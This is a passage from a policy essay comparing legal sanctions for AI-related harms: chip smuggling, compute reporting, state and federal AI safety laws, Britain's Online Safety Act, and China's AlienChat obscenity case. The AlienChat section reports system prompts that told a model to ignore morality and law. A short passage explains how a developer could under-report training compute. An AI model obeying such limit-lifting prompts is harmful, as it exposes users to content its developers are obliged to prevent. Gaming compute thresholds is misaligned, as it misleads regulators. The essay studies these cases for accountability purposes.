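Under American export controls, a company needs a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. An individual who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1m fine for each violation. The Commerce Department can also impose civil fines without proving intent and bar a person from exporting, which would end a chip trader's career.

Prosecutors have used these laws often since 2025. In November 2025 they charged four people over a scheme to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The four allegedly bought the chips through a Florida property company that had never dealt in property. In December the Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu, who owned a Texas company, had pleaded guilty to his part in exporting or trying to export at least $160m of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder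 of the server maker Super Micro, but not the company itself, with conspiring to divert servers to China.

Export controls are breach-triggered, so prosecutors don't have to show that anyone has trained a dangerous model on the chips or ever would. They can usually prove the breach from customs papers, which show whether the shipment had a licence. Wilfulness is harder to prove in theory, but smugglers tend to leave evidence of it. In the Texas case, for example, workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

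Finding the shipment is the hard part of enforcement. Chips are small for their value, and a buyer in Malaysia can resell them without telling anyone. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the conspirators filled a warehouse with dummy servers to satisfy auditors. The harsh penalties may deter less than they appear to, because smugglers don't expect to get caught.

Policy changes also weaken the threat. On the same day in December 2025 that the Justice Department announced Hsu's guilty plea, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved customers in China. Unlicensed sales remained illegal, but a jury may find it harder to treat a chip as a grave danger once the president has agreed to allow its sale to China.

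These cases have little to do with safety incidents at AI developers. Most have been against traders and middlemen, and an American developer has no reason to smuggle chips out of the country. Cloud companies come closer to what export controls prohibit, because a Chinese customer can rent chips in another country without importing any. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to this kind of remote access. If the bill became law, a cloud executive who knowingly rented chips to a forbidden customer could face the same penalties as a smuggler.

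### Reports of large training runs

Legislators use the number of computing operations in a training run as a rough guide to how capable and dangerous the model may be. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about any run above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the detailed rules, and Congress has not replaced it.

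The European Union imposes a similar duty at a lower threshold. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the training of a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ operations, or after learning that it will. The Commission can fine the company for failing to notify or for giving false information when asked. The Act does not make the person who signed the notification liable.

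A developer could hardly hide a whole training run of this size from a determined inspector, because months of electricity bills and cloud invoices would reveal it. For example, 25,000 chips that each average 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second together perform 10¹⁹ operations a second. They would need about 12 days to reach the European threshold and 116 days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

It would be much easier to misstate the total. A developer whose run came to 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations could leave out the failed experiments or some of the later fine-tuning and report 0.98 × 10²⁶. The inspector would need the company's logs and a clear rule on what to count. Chinese provinces reported suspiciously many death totals just under their ceilings, so a regulator should check whether training runs also start to cluster just under a threshold.

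Even without a special offence, an American who knowingly lies to a federal agency about something important can go to prison for up to five years. That would apply to a false report on a training run if Congress restored the duty to report such runs. But prosecutors would have to prove that a particular person knew the figure was false, which could be difficult if an engineer calculated it, someone else wrote the report, and an executive signed the report without seeing the calculation.

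California Senator Scott Wiener's first AI safety bill would have required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, so the person who signed a knowingly false certification could have been prosecuted. Wiener replaced this with civil penalties in August 2024 after industry opposition, but the governor still vetoed the bill.

Accounting law shows how a personal signature might work. Since 2002 the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed American companies have had to certify their accounts. Those who knowingly certify false accounts can get up to ten years in prison, or up to 20 if the offence was wilful. Convictions have been rare. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive to stand trial for the offence, after his lawyers argued that subordinates had deceived him. A signature is still worth requiring, because it gives executives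 a reason to ask how their engineers arrived at the figures. The requirement would work best if the regulator could also fine executives who signed without asking.

### Fines on companies for unsafe deployment

The main laws on frontier models penalise companies, not their managers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. According to Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, developers must report within 15 days and the law protects whistleblowers. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1m per violation. The law counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500m, so the penalty for a single violation cannot exceed 0.2% of that revenue.

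This leniency was deliberate. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, Wiener said that the new bill moved away from liability and towards transparency. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar, with penalties of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. Neither law makes a chief executive personally liable.

European fines are much larger. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to €15m or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and a company that uses AI in a prohibited way can be fined up to 7% of turnover. The Commission could fine an individual who develops a model alone, because that person is its provider, but not the chief executive of a company that develops one. EU countries may add some penalties of their own.

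American laws also concentrate on very large disasters. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American bills set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1bn of damage, while European rules also cover harms such as large-scale manipulation. A developer can therefore cause considerable harm before the strictest American provisions apply.

Anthropic has proposed something similar at the federal level. In October 2026 Politico reported that the company had been showing members of Congress a draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Outside evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finding certain kinds of imminent danger. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt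 the model. Anthropic's published proposals also include fines based on a company's global revenue that rise for repeated violations, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*. None of these accounts mentions a penalty for an executive.

Critics have mostly attacked the draft's threshold. The government could act only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1bn in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that neither a model likely to kill only a few people nor one that helped with fraud would qualify. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law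 & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House.

The high threshold is easier to defend for halting a model than for sanctioning a person. Switching off a widely used model disrupts millions of users, so a government should need strong grounds to do it. Fining an executive who skipped a required test disrupts nobody else, so a government need not wait until 50 lives are in danger. The draft would be better if it kept the court order for emergencies and added small personal fines for missed tests and late reports.

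The draft would let developers pay their evaluators, as long as payment didn't depend on the result. The Commerce Department should choose the evaluators itself, for the same reason that factories shouldn't choose their own auditors.

Federal policy has otherwise relied on persuasion and occasional pressure. An executive order of June 2026 only encourages developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). An executive who ignores this request breaks no rule. Yet CNA reports that the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks that month, so it can act against a product even without a sanction for the people who released it.

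An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead protect frontier developers from liability for causing 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn of property damage, Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. The best argument against personal sanctions is that the company should pay for the harm instead, so anyone who accepts that argument should oppose the bill.

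### Criminal offences in Britain and China

Britain's Online Safety Act comes closer to holding managers responsible. It covers services where people share content or search the internet, including some AI chatbots. The regulator, Ofcom, can demand information from a company and require it to name a senior manager who is responsible for the reply. If the company ignores the demand or lies, it commits a crime, and so does the named manager if they did not take all reasonable steps to prevent it. The maximum penalty is a fine for some of these offences and two years in prison for others.

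Managers can also go to prison over safety itself, but only after a long process. Ofcom must first find that the company broke certain duties to protect children and order it to fix the breach. If the company disobeys the order, an officer who agreed to this, or whose neglect allowed it, can be convicted. Ofcom will already have set out in writing what the company must do and by when, so there is no dispute about what the manager should have foreseen. The drawback is that the manager is not punished for the first breach, however many children it harmed.

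Ofcom does not appear to have prosecuted a senior manager yet. Like the British regime for bankers, the offences apply to someone named beforehand, but they cover a much narrower set of duties.

The people who have gone to prison over an AI service ran AlienChat, a small Chinese app launched in 2023 that let users talk to invented companions. Zhang (2026), in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, reports that its two developers connected it to foreign language models without the required security assessment or registration. They wrote system prompts (standing instructions to the model) saying that explicit sexual content was allowed and that the model need not follow morality, ethics or law. Police arrested the two in April 2024 after a user complained. By then, 116,000 people had registered and 24,000 had paid.

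In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two defendants of producing obscene material for profit, and sentenced one of them to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. Experts had examined 12,495 chat segments from 150 randomly chosen paying users. They judged 3,618 segments (29%) obscene, including at least one from each of 141 users. Because obscene content was so common, the defendants would have struggled to claim that the model had produced it only once or twice without their knowledge.

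On appeal, the defence argued that the prompts were meant to make the companions livelier and that users had steered the conversations. A defence lawyer asked the court for an experiment to test whether the same prompts would always produce obscene replies. The request was sensible because the experiment would have separated the developers' contribution from the users' and the model's. The trial court had considered the output highly controllable and predictable, according to *內地首宗AI陪聊App涉黃案二審未宣判* (2026) from 經濟通, a Hong Kong financial news service. The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) reports that the appeal judges adjourned the first hearing in January to seek expert opinions.

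The judges held a second hearing in May and ruled on 3 December 2026. They left both sentences unchanged but changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material, the defence lawyer told 扬子晚报 (*国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判*, 2026). This is odd because the trial court had accepted that private chats lacked the usual features of dissemination. Chinese authorities had disagreed about the offence from the start. Police recommended a charge of producing the material, but prosecutors charged dissemination (刘, *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判*, 2026).

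The deployment offence in the AlienChat case was easy to prove because the developers had written down what they wanted the model to do, and it did so in more than a quarter of the sampled conversations. A prosecutor charging someone over the attack on Hugging Face would have no instruction to attack and no long record of the same behaviour that the person had chosen to tolerate. AlienChat was also not a safety incident like a mine explosion or an escaped agent, and other countries might not have punished anyone for private chats between adults and a machine.

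China has since issued special rules for services like AlienChat. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) explains that five government departments published them in April 2026, with effect from 15 July, and that they deal mainly with the risk that human-like systems will manipulate users' emotions. Such manipulation will be much harder to prove, especially against one named manager, than obscenity, which experts can recognise fairly easily in a transcript.

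### When a company breaks its own safety policy

Frontier developers also set rules for themselves. A typical safety policy lists dangerous abilities to test for and the safeguards required before releasing a model that shows them. If an executive releases such a model without those safeguards, the board can dismiss the executive, cut their bonus or cancel their share awards.

The policy alone may not be enough, because an executive can challenge a penalty that the employment contract doesn't allow. The board should put the penalty in the contract and in the terms of the share awards. For example, an executive might hold $40m of awards that vest in four equal parts, and lose the next $10m for approving a release without a required test. The executive would know the penalty in advance, and the board would not have to negotiate it during a crisis.

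Boards are often too weak to sanction a founder. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had not accused him of breaking a safety policy, but a board that did so would face the same pressure. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes, so the directors serve only as long as he wants them to.

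Outsiders usually cannot enforce a promise that a company has made only to itself. Six technology companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026, and the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The committee could be useful if it had the power to dock executives' pay, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

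Shareholders are a partial exception, because under Delaware law they can sue directors on the company's behalf for making no real effort to oversee its most important risks. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed such a case against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Boeing's directors settled a similar case over the 737 MAX for $237.5m in 2021. Insurers paid, so the directors bore little of the cost. People who own no shares can't sue in this way.

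SB 53 makes a large developer's published framework binding. If the framework requires an outside test before release and the company skips it, the attorney general can seek a penalty from the company. The board still has to decide whether to punish the executive who approved the release, though a public finding of a violation would make it harder for the board to do nothing.

The first dispute under the law shows that whether a company has broken its promise can depend on how the promise is worded. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

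Making safety promises legally binding also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that promises "three weeks of outside testing" can break the law by testing for two, but a developer that promises only "appropriate testing" will almost never break it. SB 53 also lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change. Legislators can limit this by setting a legal minimum, such as an outside test of containment before any evaluation of hacking ability, and letting companies make stricter promises. Personal sanctions should apply only to breaches of that minimum and to lies about whether the company kept its promises, because otherwise the executives with the most ambitious policies would run the greatest personal risk.

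### Trigger, reach and proof compared

| Rule | Trigger | Person reached | Sanction | Ease of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data: Chinese law | A breach under the personal information law; harm or a refusal to correct the problem under the cybersecurity law | Managers and staff directly responsible, including chief executives | Fines of up to 1m yuan; under the personal information law, also a temporary ban from senior posts | Easy where records are missing or the company collected too much; the regulator gave little evidence of personal fault in the Didi case |
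| Data: US law | Poor security, or deceiving a regulator | Rellas as chief executive; Sullivan as security chief | An order that applies at future companies; probation and a fine | Harder for poor security, easier for a documented lie |
| Compute: chip exports | Shipping without a licence | Mostly traders and middlemen | Up to 20 years in prison | Easy once investigators find the shipment, but many are hard to find |
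| Compute: training reports | Failing to notify the EU, or giving it false information | Nobody personally under the AI Act | Company fines | A hidden run is easy to prove; a total just under the threshold is not |
| Deployment: frontier AI laws | Breaking a duty to publish, report or follow a framework | Nobody personally in California, New York or under the EU's rules for general-purpose models | Company fines | Easy for a missed deadline, hard for a vague promise |
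| Deployment: British online safety law | Lying to Ofcom, ignoring its demands or disobeying certain orders | The named senior manager, or an officer at fault | A fine or up to two years in prison | Fairly easy, because Ofcom has already put its demand in writing |
| Deployment: Chinese obscenity law | Producing or disseminating obscene material for profit | The developers of AlienChat | Four years and 18 months in prison | Easy in that case, because of the written prompts and thousands of chats |
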